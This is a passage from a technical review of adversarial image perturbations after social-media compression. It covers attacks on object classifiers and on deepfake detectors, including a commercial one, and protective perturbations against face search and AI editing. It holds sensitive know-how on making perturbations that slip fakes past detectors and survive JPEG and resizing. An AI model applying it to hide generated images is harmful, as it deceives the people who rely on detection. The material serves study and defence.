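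### Why minimal perturbations are the most fragile

The plain Carlini-Wagner attack fooled VGG-19 on every image before upload but on only 12 per cent afterwards. Its success rate fell because its perturbed images lie so close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

A classifier's margin on an image is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. If the clean image has a margin of 5, a minimal perturbation might lower it by 5.1, to −0.1. If the upload then removes a tenth of the perturbation's effect, the reduction shrinks to 4.59, the margin rises to 0.41 and the classifier is right again. Another perturbation might lower the margin by 15, to −10. The same proportional loss would raise it only to −8.5, so the classifier would still be wrong.

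In general, a perturbation survives if

r · d > m

where m is the clean image's margin, d is the amount by which the perturbation lowers it, and r is the share of that effect left after the upload. The minimal perturbation in the example needs to keep 98 per cent of its effect, and the larger one needs only a third. This assumes that the upload does not change the clean image's own margin.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, explain the success of compression defences in much the same way. Compression can remove the parts of a perturbation that pushed the image over the decision boundary, which moves the image back towards the correct label. In their experiments, compressing the image before the attack had the opposite effect, because it reduced the clean image's margin and made the perturbation more damaging.

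The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary because of its loss, which adds the size of the perturbation to a term that measures the margin but ignores any fall below −k. Liu and colleagues set k to 0, so once the label was wrong, the attack could lower the loss only by shrinking the perturbation. A higher k would have left some room for damage but required a larger perturbation, so this fragility is partly due to the choice of k.

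The robust version reached 70 per cent after upload, but it applied the same rule to the simulated upload. Nothing in that rule favoured pushing the simulated image beyond the boundary, leaving little room for errors in the simulator. The robust version also kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier on the unaltered file, even if the simulated copy was still classified correctly. This helps explain why its score was 100 per cent before upload but much lower afterwards.

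An attack that takes a single gradient step can survive upload better than PGD, even though PGD normally pushes an image further past the boundary. On VGG-19, the one-step attack succeeded on 81.5 per cent of images after upload, compared with 45.0 per cent for PGD. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their printed photographs. In the terms used above, PGD has a larger d but a smaller r.

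Liu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over ComModel and JPEG modelling shrank as the perturbations grew larger, because even a cruder attack then pushes most images well past the decision boundary.

### Perturbations made for another platform

The results so far are for an attacker who knows where the image will go. Liu and colleagues also tested their Facebook-optimised perturbations on WeChat and QQ. The table gives success rates after upload, again in per cent and against VGG-19.

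| Attack | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 45.0 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
| PGD made for Facebook | 93.0 | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Plain one-step | 81.5 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| One-step made for Facebook | 90.5 | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| Plain Carlini-Wagner | 12.0 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner made for Facebook | 70.0 | 37.5 | 46.5 |

PGD perturbations made for Facebook almost always worked there but failed about three times in four on WeChat and QQ. Their success rate was 48 percentage points higher than plain PGD's on Facebook and only five or six points higher on the other two platforms, where the gaps could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

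Liu and colleagues write that their method generalises to other platforms. The Carlini-Wagner results partly support this, since modelling Facebook raised success on QQ from 12.0 to 46.5 per cent. But none of the perturbations made for Facebook worked on even half of the images on the other platforms.

The quality factors explain part of the failure. Facebook's quantisation steps are small enough that the optimiser can use changes to fine patterns, which WeChat's compression then rounds away. But the quality factors do not explain why PGD did about equally badly on QQ, where the usual quality factor is much closer to Facebook's. The platforms may also differ in how they filter or resize images.

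The Carlini-Wagner perturbations made for Facebook survived better elsewhere than the PGD ones, which is also odd because they were smaller overall, typically changing each pixel value by less than half a level. One possible reason is that the PGD attack could not change any value by more than one level, whereas Carlini-Wagner could make changes in a few places large enough to survive coarser rounding.

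The missing baseline matters most for the lowest scores in the table. Plain Carlini-Wagner perturbations succeeded slightly more often on WeChat than on Facebook, although WeChat compresses images far more heavily and should destroy more of the perturbations. Some of the WeChat successes were probably images that the classifier would have mislabeled after compression even without a perturbation.

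Simulating the platform used for the upload did help, but these tests used larger perturbation budgets. With a budget of 3/255 and a simulator trained on WeChat, PGD succeeded on 64 per cent of images after upload, against 20 per cent for plain PGD. On QQ, with a budget of 2/255, the figures were 60 and 8 per cent. Plain PGD did no better with these budgets than with 1/255, when it succeeded on 19.5 per cent of images on WeChat and 21.0 per cent on QQ. Its apparent drop on QQ is hard to explain except as noise or a difference between the test sets, since 8 per cent is only four of 50 images.

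Liu and colleagues did not try to make one perturbation work on all three platforms. An attacker could in principle add a simulator for each platform to the joint loss, but the perturbation would then have to survive the harshest platform and would probably need to be more visible.

### A further defence after the upload

A model's operator can defend against adversarial perturbations by processing an image again after downloading it. Liu and colleagues tested six such defences on images that had gone through Facebook, this time with ResNet-50 as the target. The attacker did not know about the defences and optimised the perturbations only for Facebook's processing.

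| Processing after the upload | Plain PGD | PGD made for Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 88.5% |
| Fewer shades per colour | 25.0% | 41.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 23.5% | 41.5% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 19.5% | 39.5% |
| Feature distillation, a modified JPEG | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| ComDefend, a neural compressor | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| A neural purifier | 31.0% | 34.0% |

Each defence cut the success rate of the Facebook perturbations by at least half. Their average success rate against the six defences was 39.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues give a higher average, 46.4 per cent, because they include the result without a defence.

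The JPEG row is the most relevant to sharing. Compressing the images again, at a lower quality than the attacker had modelled, reduced the success rate from 88.5 to 39.5 per cent. Something similar could happen when someone downloads a picture from Facebook and posts it on a platform that compresses it more strongly.

The defences also damage clean images, so they may have removed more of the perturbations than these figures suggest. Plain Carlini-Wagner perturbations succeeded on 19.0 per cent of images after the upload alone, but on 34.5 per cent after both the upload and feature distillation. The defence probably caused new errors of its own, since it is unlikely to have revived perturbations that had stopped working. All eight attacks that Liu and colleagues tried scored between 34.5 and 45.0 per cent with this defence, however well they had done without it.

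An attacker who knew about the extra processing could include it in the simulated upload, as the adaptive attacks of 2018 did with compression defences. The table therefore shows how well perturbations survive processing the attacker did not expect, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

### How long a measured pipeline lasts

Platforms can change their processing at any time without notice. Published measurements of Facebook's processing differ considerably, though some of the differences may come from the measurement methods rather than the platform.

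Chuman, Iida and colleagues (2018), in *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems*, found that Facebook recompressed every JPEG they uploaded, at quality factors from 71 to 85, and halved the colour resolution in both directions. *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023) reported a quality factor of 71 for small images that were already compressed at 85 or below. Liu and colleagues (2023) usually found 92, but they uploaded PNG files, which are lossless, so Facebook may have treated the two formats differently.

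In *TrueFake*, the largest recent measurement, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) shared 60,000 real and generated images on each of three platforms.

| Source | Platform | Quality factor | Shrinks images larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuman and colleagues | Facebook | 71 to 85 | 2,048 pixels, or 960 in low-quality mode |
| Chuman and colleagues | Twitter | 85, if recompressed | 4,096 pixels |
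| Liu and colleagues | Facebook | usually 92 | 2,048 pixels |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues | Facebook | 61 to 92 | 720 pixels wide |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues | X, formerly Twitter | 87 | 1,200 pixels wide |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues | Telegram | 85 | 800 pixels high |

The drop in Facebook's size limit from 2,048 to 720 pixels may not be a change in policy, though such a drop would matter a lot to a perturbation on a large photograph. *P3* (2013) reported that Facebook made several versions of each photograph, the largest 720 by 720 pixels. Dell'Anna and colleagues collected their images through the platforms' programming interfaces, which may return a smaller version than the site shows.

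How an image is uploaded also matters. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), which traces generated images to the model that made them, used images pasted into WeChat chats instead of sent as files or in WeChat's "original" mode. Its Facebook images were retrieved with the site's tool for exporting account data. A quality factor measured with one upload or download method may not apply to another.

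Dell'Anna and colleagues found that X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged, so uploading such an image there would not test whether a perturbation survives re-encoding. *So-Fake* (2025) found that estimated JPEG quality differed noticeably between images collected from different platforms.

Some researchers rely on old measurements. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), which proposes a detector for compressed deepfakes, bases its account of platform processing on a 2016 study of Facebook.

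In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) compared video uploads from 2021 with new ones. They estimate a platform's resizing and compression settings from a sample of uploaded videos, then apply those settings to other videos so that developers can train detectors on realistic copies. The method worked for both years, but they had to estimate the settings again for the new uploads. It was less consistent on Facebook and YouTube in 2025, where upload limits left them with fewer samples. Compression strength also varied with a video's content and length, even at the same resolution, so no single setting describes a platform.

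These newer measurements did not involve adversarial perturbations. In *Three-in-One*, Lv, Tang and colleagues (2024) did test perturbations, meant to protect faces from image search, on Facebook, WeChat and the microblogging site Weibo. They report that their method improved on earlier ones by up to 33 per cent under simulated processing, but only by up to 10 per cent on the real platforms.

There seems to be no published test of whether Liu and colleagues' Facebook perturbations still work on Facebook today. If the site compressed an image at quality 71, half a quantisation step would exceed 8 in 44 of the 64 positions, compared with 6 positions at quality 92. Quality 71 is harsher than QQ's usual compression and fairly close to WeChat's. Facebook perturbations failed on both of those platforms, so they could plausibly fail on Facebook too if it changed its settings.

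## AI-generated images after simulated social-media processing

Liu and colleagues tested object classifiers on images uploaded to social media. Researchers studying AI-generated images have attacked deepfake detectors, often without access to the detectors' parameters, but they only simulated social-media processing.

The most comprehensive of these studies is by Mavali and colleagues, who first posted it in 2024 as *Fake It Until You Break It*. The figures here come from their June 2026 revision.

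### The images and the simulated damage

Two of the four detectors are Corvi, a convolutional network, and UnivFD, which uses CLIP's features. The other two are DRCT-CLIP, which is based on CLIP, and DRCT-ConvB, a convolutional network. Both are trained with a method called DRCT, which passes real photographs through an image generator and uses the results as difficult training examples. These images keep the photographs' appearance but pick up the generator's traces.

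The test set has 1,500 images, 500 from each of three collections, half of them real and half generated. The generated images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one collection and from GPT-4o in another. The third collection, Chameleon, consists of images that human annotators had misjudged. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Mavali and colleagues then degraded the perturbed images at one of two levels. Medium degradation shrinks an image to 75 per cent of its size and compresses it at quality 50. High degradation blurs the image, shrinks it to half its size, compresses it at quality 20 and adds random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255, three times the perturbation budget.

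Shrinking an image before compression makes the compression harsher. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels repeats every 6 at 75 per cent size and every 4 at half size, so it moves towards the finer DCT patterns, where the quantisation steps are mostly larger. At quality 20, the steps are also 2.5 times as large as at quality 50, and in 36 of the 64 positions half a step exceeds 64, the most that a perturbation budget of 8 can shift any coefficient.

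Mavali and colleagues simulated these levels instead of uploading to one platform, to cover the range of processing an image may undergo online. They consider medium degradation the closer match to ordinary social media, and high degradation a stand-in for extreme cases such as repeated processing. The medium level is already fairly strict, since its quality factor of 50 is below even WeChat's usual 58.

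### Attacking a detector through surrogates

In the main tests, the attacker did not have the target detector's parameters. Mavali and colleagues tried five attacks:

- Single-surrogate PGD computes the perturbation on one of the other detectors.
- The ensemble attack computes it on the other three detectors together.
- The diverse-input attack does the same, but randomly resizes the image during the optimisation.
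- The universal attack looks for one fixed pattern that works on any image.
- The query attack uses no surrogate and estimates the gradient from at most 500 queries to the target.

The table shows average AUROC over the four detectors and three collections.

| Attack | No degradation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
| Single-surrogate PGD | 48.8 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.1 | 16.4 | 50.0 |
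| Diverse-input | 0.0 | 1.5 | 28.2 |
| Universal | 7.6 | 41.0 | 52.8 |
| Query | 73.8 | 65.7 | 57.1 |

The first row is the control that many earlier experiments lacked. After medium degradation, single-surrogate PGD reduced detector performance by 22.5 points relative to unperturbed images processed the same way, compared with 38.7 points before degradation. The diverse-input attack lost very little of its effect at the medium level and kept the average ranking reversed at the high level. Demchenko and colleagues found that compression at quality 90 only slightly helped reconstruction-based detectors under attack.

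These AUROC figures overstate how well someone could hide fakes, because the attacks also made real images look fake. Suppose a detector scores fakes 4 points above real images on average, and a perturbation can move any score by 3 points. If the attacker perturbs only the fakes, they still score 1 point higher than the real images, and AUROC stays above 50. If the attacker also perturbs the real images, the fakes score 2 points lower, and AUROC falls below 50. The first case is more realistic because most real photographs on a platform carry no perturbation.

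PGD perturbations from DRCT-ConvB lowered UnivFD's AUROC only from 89.5 to 85.1 after medium degradation, but from 89.7 to 68.3 after high degradation. It would also be strange for such a weak perturbation to do about five times as much harm after heavy blur, compression and noise.

Every other attack shows a large gap on UnivFD at this level too. The unperturbed images may have gone through slightly different processing, or the noise may interact with what remains of the perturbations. Either way, the medium results are easier to interpret.

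### Two sets of averages

The averages in the paper's text differ from those in its main results table, which is the source of the table above. For attacks without degradation, the text gives an average AUROC of 14.0 for the ensemble attack (0.1 in the table) and 2.0 for the diverse-input attack (0.0 in the table). It also gives 36.8 for the universal attack (7.6 in the table).

The higher figures match the averages of an appendix that lists each image collection separately. The main table and the appendix averages agree on UnivFD but not on the other three detectors. For Corvi under the ensemble attack, the main table lists 0.0, while the appendix figures average 50.3.

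The two tables differ most on the ensemble attack after medium degradation, with averages of 16.4 and 42.7. They differ less on the diverse-input attack, which averages 1.5 or 8.7 after medium degradation and 28.2 or 43.5 after high degradation. Both tables therefore show that the diverse-input attack survived medium degradation well.

The near-zero figures in the main table of Mavali and colleagues look too low compared with the results of a similar experiment. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked each of seven detectors, using the other six as surrogates. With a budget of 8/255, AUROC fell by 64.8 per cent on average. Mavali and colleagues used only three surrogates, but their main table implies a fall of almost 100 per cent, and their text implies a fall of 84 per cent. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Eddoubi and colleagues used different images and retrained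 some of the detectors.

### Random resizing as a form of EOT

The results for UnivFD are the safest guide to what random resizing adds, because both sets of figures agree on them.

| Attack on UnivFD | No degradation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| Ensemble | 0.0 | 51.5 | 63.7 |
| Diverse-input | 0.1 | 6.0 | 47.9 |

Without degradation, both attacks reversed the ranking almost completely. After medium degradation, only the diverse-input attack still controlled it.

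The diverse-input attack solves this problem:

maximise E[ (1/M) · Σ L(fₘ(r(x′)), y) ] over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here r is a random resizing, E is the average over such resizings, and f₁ to f_M are the M surrogate detectors. With the ensemble fixed, this is EOT with resizing as the only transformation. The usual form of the attack draws one new size at each step, so it estimates the average from a single sample and relies on many steps to smooth out the noise.

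The method was originally meant to help perturbations transfer, but random resizing also discourages very fine patterns, which fade or change whenever the image changes size.

That is probably why the perturbations survived JPEG compression even though the optimisation did not include it, as happened with Hussain and colleagues' videos under MJPEG.

Part of the advantage may instead come from larger perturbations. The diverse-input attack changed the images more than the ensemble attack did, even though both had the same limit per pixel value. Mavali and colleagues did not compare the two at equal distortion, which would have separated the effect of resizing from that of a larger change.

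### Why the universal pattern is fragile

An attacker computes a universal perturbation only once, but it has to suit many images. It therefore usually lowers each image's margin by less than a perturbation made for that image would, so it can lose less of its effect to processing before the attack fails.

Mavali and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a generic pattern stops working after even small alterations. Average detection AUROC under this attack rose from 7.6 to 41.0 after medium degradation, the largest recovery among the five attacks.

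Most of that recovery came from the two CLIP-based detectors, so the universal pattern was fragile mainly against them. UnivFD's AUROC rose from 28.6 to 79.4 and DRCT-CLIP's from 0.0 to 62.1, but Corvi's rose only from 1.5 to 9.9 and DRCT-ConvB's from 0.1 to 12.5. The appendix figures differ but show the same split, and in them Corvi does not recover at all.

*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) describes earlier research in which perturbations aimed at CLIP-based detectors affected lower frequencies than those aimed at convolutional ones. Compression should spare the lower frequencies, so the frequencies alone would suggest that perturbations aimed at CLIP-based detectors survive it better, which is the opposite of this result.

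Yet single-surrogate PGD shows the same split as the universal attack. Perturbations from DRCT-CLIP reduced UnivFD's AUROC to 18.0, which rose to 61.5 after medium degradation. Perturbations from Corvi reduced DRCT-ConvB's AUROC to 0.7, which rose only to 5.5. The Corvi perturbations may have pushed the scores much further past the point of reversal, but an AUROC near 0 can't show how far.

### A commercial detector

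Mavali and colleagues also tried the diverse-input attack on a commercial detector from the company Hive, using all four research detectors as surrogates. On 200 images, Hive's average AUROC fell from 98.9 to 76.6 at a budget of 8/255. They informed the company before publishing, and it confirmed the results.

Some of the drop in accuracy came from false alarms. At Hive's suggested threshold, the detector correctly classified 82.0 per cent of the perturbed fakes from Chameleon but only 69.4 per cent of the perturbed real images. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong perturbations can look synthetic on these high-resolution images, which would work against someone trying to hide a fake.

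The paper reports only clean and attacked results for Hive and does not mention degrading the images first. The test therefore shows that perturbations can transfer to an unknown commercial system, but not whether they would still work after the images are shared on social media.

### Changes made while the image is generated

An attacker who controls the image generator can steer the generation itself instead of perturbing a finished image, as Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) do in *TIGA*. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps until an image appears. At each step, TIGA nudges the unfinished image in a direction that should make the target detector more likely to classify the result as real. It finds that direction using the gradients of surrogate detectors and queries to the target.

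The remaining steps blend each nudge into the picture, so the face may end up with slightly different hair colour or skin tone rather than a faint pattern on top. TIGA's changes are adversarial perturbations only in a loose sense, because the method has no finished original and no limit on how much any pixel value may change. An attacker can't use it to disguise an existing fake.

Du and colleagues compared TIGA with six attacks that changed finished images by up to 16/255. They then re-scored the images after blur, random noise, JPEG compression and resizing. The table shows the percentage of images that a detector built on ResNet-50 labelled real. FGSM is the one-step gradient attack. Square adds random coloured squares, and SimBA makes small changes one at a time. Both keep the changes that raise the detector's score for "real".

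| Attack | Before processing | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 | Quarter size | Noise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 38.3 | 100 |
| PGD | 28.2 | 31.3 | 88.4 | 6.1 | 100 |
| Square | 99.1 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 9.1 | 100 |
| SimBA | 78.6 | 1.3 | 86.0 | 1.6 | 100 |
| TIGA | 100 | 92.4 | 97.3 | 78.4 | 100 |

When Du and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their width and height, the success rates of PGD, Square and SimBA fell below 10 per cent, as did that of BruSLe, which changes only a small share of the pixels. TIGA still succeeded on 78.42 per cent of images. Shrinking by that much averages away most pixel patterns but not a change in hair colour.

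Square and SimBA were about equally weak after shrinking, but Square was much stronger than SimBA after ordinary compression. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) reports the same difference for an object classifier, where SimBA's perturbations rarely survived JPEG and Square's often did. This is probably because Square changes large blocks of neighbouring pixels together.

The single-digit results apply mainly to ResNet-50. At quarter size, PGD still succeeded on between 45 and 69 per cent of images against the other three detectors, and FGSM on between 61 and 85 per cent. PGD's low score on ResNet-50 is also weak evidence of how well its perturbations survive, because they were computed on a different detector and had initially succeeded on only 28.2 per cent of images.

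TIGA was the most consistent across detectors, but some ordinary perturbations with a budget of 16/255 survived almost perfectly on some of them. Against a detector built on EfficientNet, another convolutional network, PGD had a success rate of 99.9 per cent after compression at quality 50 and 99.1 per cent after resizing to half size. Du and colleagues' conclusion that TIGA alone survives realistic processing is therefore too strong.

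### When every attack seems to succeed

In the last column of the table, every attack has a success rate of 100 per cent. The noise is as strong as in Mavali and colleagues' high degradation.

The detector labelled 0.9 per cent of SimBA's images real at a noise level of 0.01, 41.9 per cent at 0.05 and 94.7 per cent at 0.08. Adding random noise should not repair a perturbation that had already stopped working, so the noise itself must have caused the increase. Du and colleagues also interpret the result this way, and suggest that noise takes the images outside the range of the detectors' training data.

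Compression at quality 10 would probably let most fakes pass as real even without a perturbation. SimBA's success rate was 2.4 per cent at quality 30 but 86.0 per cent at quality 10. Du and colleagues nevertheless count TIGA's 97.3 per cent success rate at quality 10 as evidence that its perturbations survive compression.

The study did not re-score unperturbed images after processing, so it did not directly test whether processing alone makes the detector miss fakes. SimBA's images are a rough substitute in settings where their perturbations have nearly vanished. At quarter size, the detector labelled only 1.6 per cent of them real, so shrinking alone probably does not make it miss many fakes. It labelled 78.4 per cent of TIGA's images real in the same setting, which therefore seems to be an effect of TIGA's perturbations.

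The noise result also depends on the detector. At the highest noise level, SimBA's success rate on Swin-T, a transformer network, was only 31.9 per cent and Square's was 40.7 per cent. The same processing can therefore distort an evaluation badly for one detector and much less for another.

### Perturbations made for the wrong detector

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control. It tested four detectors on fakes from five generators and measured recall, the share of fakes that a detector still catches, so low recall means the attack succeeded.

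One of their attacks, MIG, is an iterative method with a budget of 16/255. It averages gradients along a path of altered versions of the image to make the perturbation less specific to one network. Another, Tricker, is a neural network trained to rewrite any fake in a single pass. The table gives average recall in per cent.

| Attack | No processing | JPEG, quality 75 | Blur | Half size | Double size |
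|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 55.1 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| MIG, made for the target | 1.6 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| MIG, made for another detector | 45.8 | 46.4 | 77.8 | 49.5 | 45.0 |
| Tricker, made for the target | 0.7 | 32.2 | 59.2 | 24.7 | 13.9 |
| Tricker, made for another detector | 68.0 | 54.8 | 81.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |

MIG perturbations made for the target survived compression and resizing almost completely, although the attack did not model either. Blur weakened them much more. The attack's perturbation budget was twice the one Mavali and colleagues used, and the attacker had exact gradients.

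Perturbations made for another detector lost most of their own effect after JPEG compression. Without compression, they lowered recall by 44.6 points, from 90.4 to 45.8 per cent. Compression alone lowered recall to 55.1 per cent, and perturbing the images before compression lowered it only a further 8.7 points, to 46.4 per cent. Awad and colleagues describe MIG as comparatively stable because recall on the perturbed images barely changed after compression, but this comparison doesn't account for the drop caused by compression alone.

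GramNet, a convolutional network that detects unusual textures, distorts the averages. JPEG compression at quality 75 alone cut its recall from 93.5 to 0.5 per cent, leaving almost no recall for the attacks to reduce. Across the other three detectors, average recall was 73.3 per cent after compression alone, and transferred MIG perturbations lowered it to 61.8 per cent, a still modest drop of 11.5 points.

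How well a transferred perturbation survives compression depends on both the surrogate detector it was made for and the detector it is used against. RINE and D³ both build on CLIP, and MIG perturbations made for RINE reduced D³'s recall on compressed images from 63.2 to 10.9 per cent. The wrong surrogate can make compressed fakes easier to detect. Perturbations made for GramNet raised RINE's recall on compressed fakes from 72.9 to 84.8 per cent.

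Tricker was much less durable than MIG when made for the target. Awad and colleagues trained it only to fool a detector with unprocessed images, so training did not favor changes that survive processing. In principle, an attacker could put differentiable processing between Tricker and the detector during training, as EOT does for a single image.

### Attacks that model the sharing

Unlike the attacks above, the attack in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) included JPEG compression as part of simulated sharing. It used EOT with resizing, approximated JPEG compression and screenshot-like distortions. The perturbation was confined to a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, where people often put meme text. The strip covered 22 per cent of the picture's height, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

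Without an attack, a CLIP-based detector had an AUROC of 99.6 and labelled 5.5 per cent of fake images as real. Perturbations made separately for each image lowered the AUROC to 70.5 and raised the share of fakes labelled as real to 78.0 per cent. With a single perturbation used for all images, the AUROC was 92.3 and the detector labelled 34.5 per cent of fakes as real.

The result for separate perturbations is doubtful. Budhkar and colleagues also report an accuracy of 88.5 per cent for that attack. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that misses 78 per cent of the fakes can't be more than 61 per cent accurate, even if it classifies every real image correctly.

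A second analysis of what seems to be the same attack gives an AUROC of 93.8 and a share of 35.6 per cent, close to the results for the single pattern. These figures are consistent with the accuracy reported beside them, so it is safer to assume an error rate of about a third.

Even that figure does not measure how much EOT helped, because Budhkar and colleagues report no results for processed images without a perturbation or for the same attack without EOT. Their real images were very small photographs from STL-10, enlarged to match the fakes, so the detector may have learned to recognise both the enlargement and the generator.

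The RAID benchmark provides a much larger set of images for this kind of test, with 216,000 perturbed images at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. Eddoubi and colleagues saved them as PNG files, which changed AUROC by no more than 1 point. They did not design the perturbations to survive further processing, which they leave to future work. But the benchmark also includes the original images, so a detector's developer could test survival by compressing copies of both sets, using the originals as a control.

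## Protective perturbations on photos people share

People can also perturb their own photos before posting them. The aim may be to keep face search from finding the person, make face-manipulation tools produce unusable output, or stop image generators from editing the picture or learning the person's likeness. The mathematics is much the same as for hiding a fake, but here re-encoding works against the potential victim. If a platform's compression strips the perturbation, everyone who downloads the photo gets an unprotected copy.

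### PhotoGuard and a single JPEG save

PhotoGuard, a research tool from 2023, protects photographs from editing with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The generator's encoder turns the photo into a compact code, and the edit starts from that code. The simpler version of PhotoGuard looks for a perturbation that makes the encoder treat the photo as a plain grey picture:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

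Here E is the encoder, x the photo, δ the perturbation and z the code of the grey picture. An edit that starts from the wrong code loses the original subject. A version that needs more computation also takes gradients through part of the generation process, so that the finished edit comes out wrong.

*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) showed that saving the protected photo as a JPEG undid both versions. Edits began to work again between quality 95 and 85 for the encoder version, and between 85 and 75 for the other. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Facebook's usual quality factor was 92 and WeChat's was 58, so an ordinary upload might have been enough to remove the protection. These thresholds are rough because they come from a handful of example pictures, with no success rate.

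Gaussian blur, rotation and mirroring did not restore the edits that PhotoGuard disrupts. The blur result is odd if PhotoGuard's perturbations are mostly fine detail, because blurring removes fine detail. But blurring also removes parts of the photo that an edit needs, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could not tell which patterns in the perturbations mattered for protection.

### Training against a random quality factor

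Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021) designed protection to withstand compression before PhotoGuard existed. In *TAFIM*, they trained a network to perturb face photos against three manipulation tools. Given a protected photo, each tool should output a plain colour: white for pSp, blue for SimSwap and red for StyleClip. The network takes about 11 milliseconds per photo on a graphics card, whereas optimising each perturbation separately took over 17 seconds.

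Apart from some extra terms for a pattern shared by all photos, the training loss is

‖f(J(x + δ, q)) − c‖ + λ · ‖δ‖

where f is the manipulation tool, J an approximate JPEG at quality q, c the plain colour and λ a weight that keeps the perturbation small. J replaces rounding with Korus and Memon's single sine. Each training step draws q at random from 1 to 99, so this is EOT over the quality factor.

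Drawing the compression quality at random during training mattered, because a network trained only at quality 80 did poorly on photos compressed at quality 30. Shin and Song's perturbations similarly failed at settings they had not modelled. Aneja and colleagues ran these tests with real JPEG, which is harsher than the single-sine approximation at the same nominal quality.

They also compressed photos twice, first at quality 30 and then at 80, and show example outputs that still turned white. They give no figures for this test, which is easier to pass than it sounds. After the first save, each coefficient is a multiple of the quality-30 step. The quality-80 step is about a quarter as large, so the second rounding can move a coefficient by only about an eighth of the first step. Cropping or resizing the photo between the two saves would damage the perturbation much more.

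TAFIM also depends on knowing the manipulation tool. Its perturbations worked against two tools not used in training, but both use pSp to encode the face.

### Face search after real uploads

Lv and colleagues designed perturbations against face search and tested them on real platforms. The search systems they studied turn each photo into a 64-bit string and return the photos whose strings differ from the query photo's in the fewest bits. Someone who finds one photo of a person can use it to look for others. They computed a single perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, that moves any photo's string away from those of other photos of the same person.

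To make the perturbation survive compression, they built a "compression generator". Like the platform simulators described earlier, it combines a learned network with Shin and Song's JPEG. It processes the photo in overlapping tiles and then as a whole. They alternated between improving the perturbation against the current generator and retraining the generator to make perturbed photos match the clean ones in their pixels, their bit strings and the search model's internal features.

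The second step teaches the generator to remove the perturbation, whereas Facebook compresses photos to save space, whether or not they carry one. The trained generator's processing is therefore closer to a downloader's attempt to clean the photo than to a platform's compression, although it represents only one way of cleaning it.

For each method, Lv and colleagues manually uploaded 84 photos to each platform and downloaded them again. The table gives mean average precision (in per cent), which measures how highly other photos of the same person rank in the search results, averaged over four search models. They had used one of these models to compute the perturbations. UTAP is an earlier perturbation with the same budget but no compression generator.

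| Photos after upload | Facebook | WeChat | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| UTAP | 33.0 | 33.7 | 18.8 |
| Lv and colleagues' perturbation | 23.2 | 26.1 | 17.5 |

The first row shows that search still works well on unprotected photos after an upload. Protection survived on all three platforms, but most of it did not need the compression generator. On Facebook, UTAP already lowered precision by 51 points, and the newer method lowered it by another 10. On Weibo, the difference between the two methods was about 1 point. A budget of 16/255 is large enough that much of a perturbation can survive without special design.

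Even at 23 per cent, a search still finds some photos of the right person, and a stalker may need only one.

### What "survival" means in MetaCloak-JPEG

DreamBooth teaches an image generator a particular person's face from about four to eight photos. MetaCloak, a protection from 2024, perturbs the photos so that this training fails. It optimises the perturbation against generators that are being trained on the perturbed photos, while applying random blurs, flips and crops.

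Fardin and colleagues (2026) added JPEG to these transformations, with the straight-through estimator in place of rounding's gradient. They write that about 70 per cent of the transformations include compression, but the probabilities they list add up to 85 per cent. The lowest quality factor that the optimiser can draw falls gradually:

q_min(t) = 95 − 45 · min(1, 2t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps, 200. Optimisation starts with almost lossless compression so that the gradient is useful before the rounding becomes severe. Under this formula the limit reaches 50 at step 100, but the measured limit was still 52 at step 190, which fits a schedule that spreads the fall over the whole run.

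Their headline result is a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3 per cent, which comes from this formula:

survival = √( cos(δ, δ′) · min(1, ‖δ′‖ / ‖δ‖) )

Here δ is the perturbation before compression, and δ′ is the difference between the compressed protected photo and the compressed clean one. The cosine is 1 if δ and δ′ point in the same direction, and the second factor falls below 1 if compression shrinks the perturbation. The square root makes the result look better, since 0.913 would be 0.83 without it. If the perturbation kept its full size, the cosine is 0.83, which means compression turned the perturbation by about 34 degrees.

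None of this measures whether the generator fails to learn the face. A meaningless pattern of broad patches would survive JPEG compression and score close to 100 per cent without protecting anyone.

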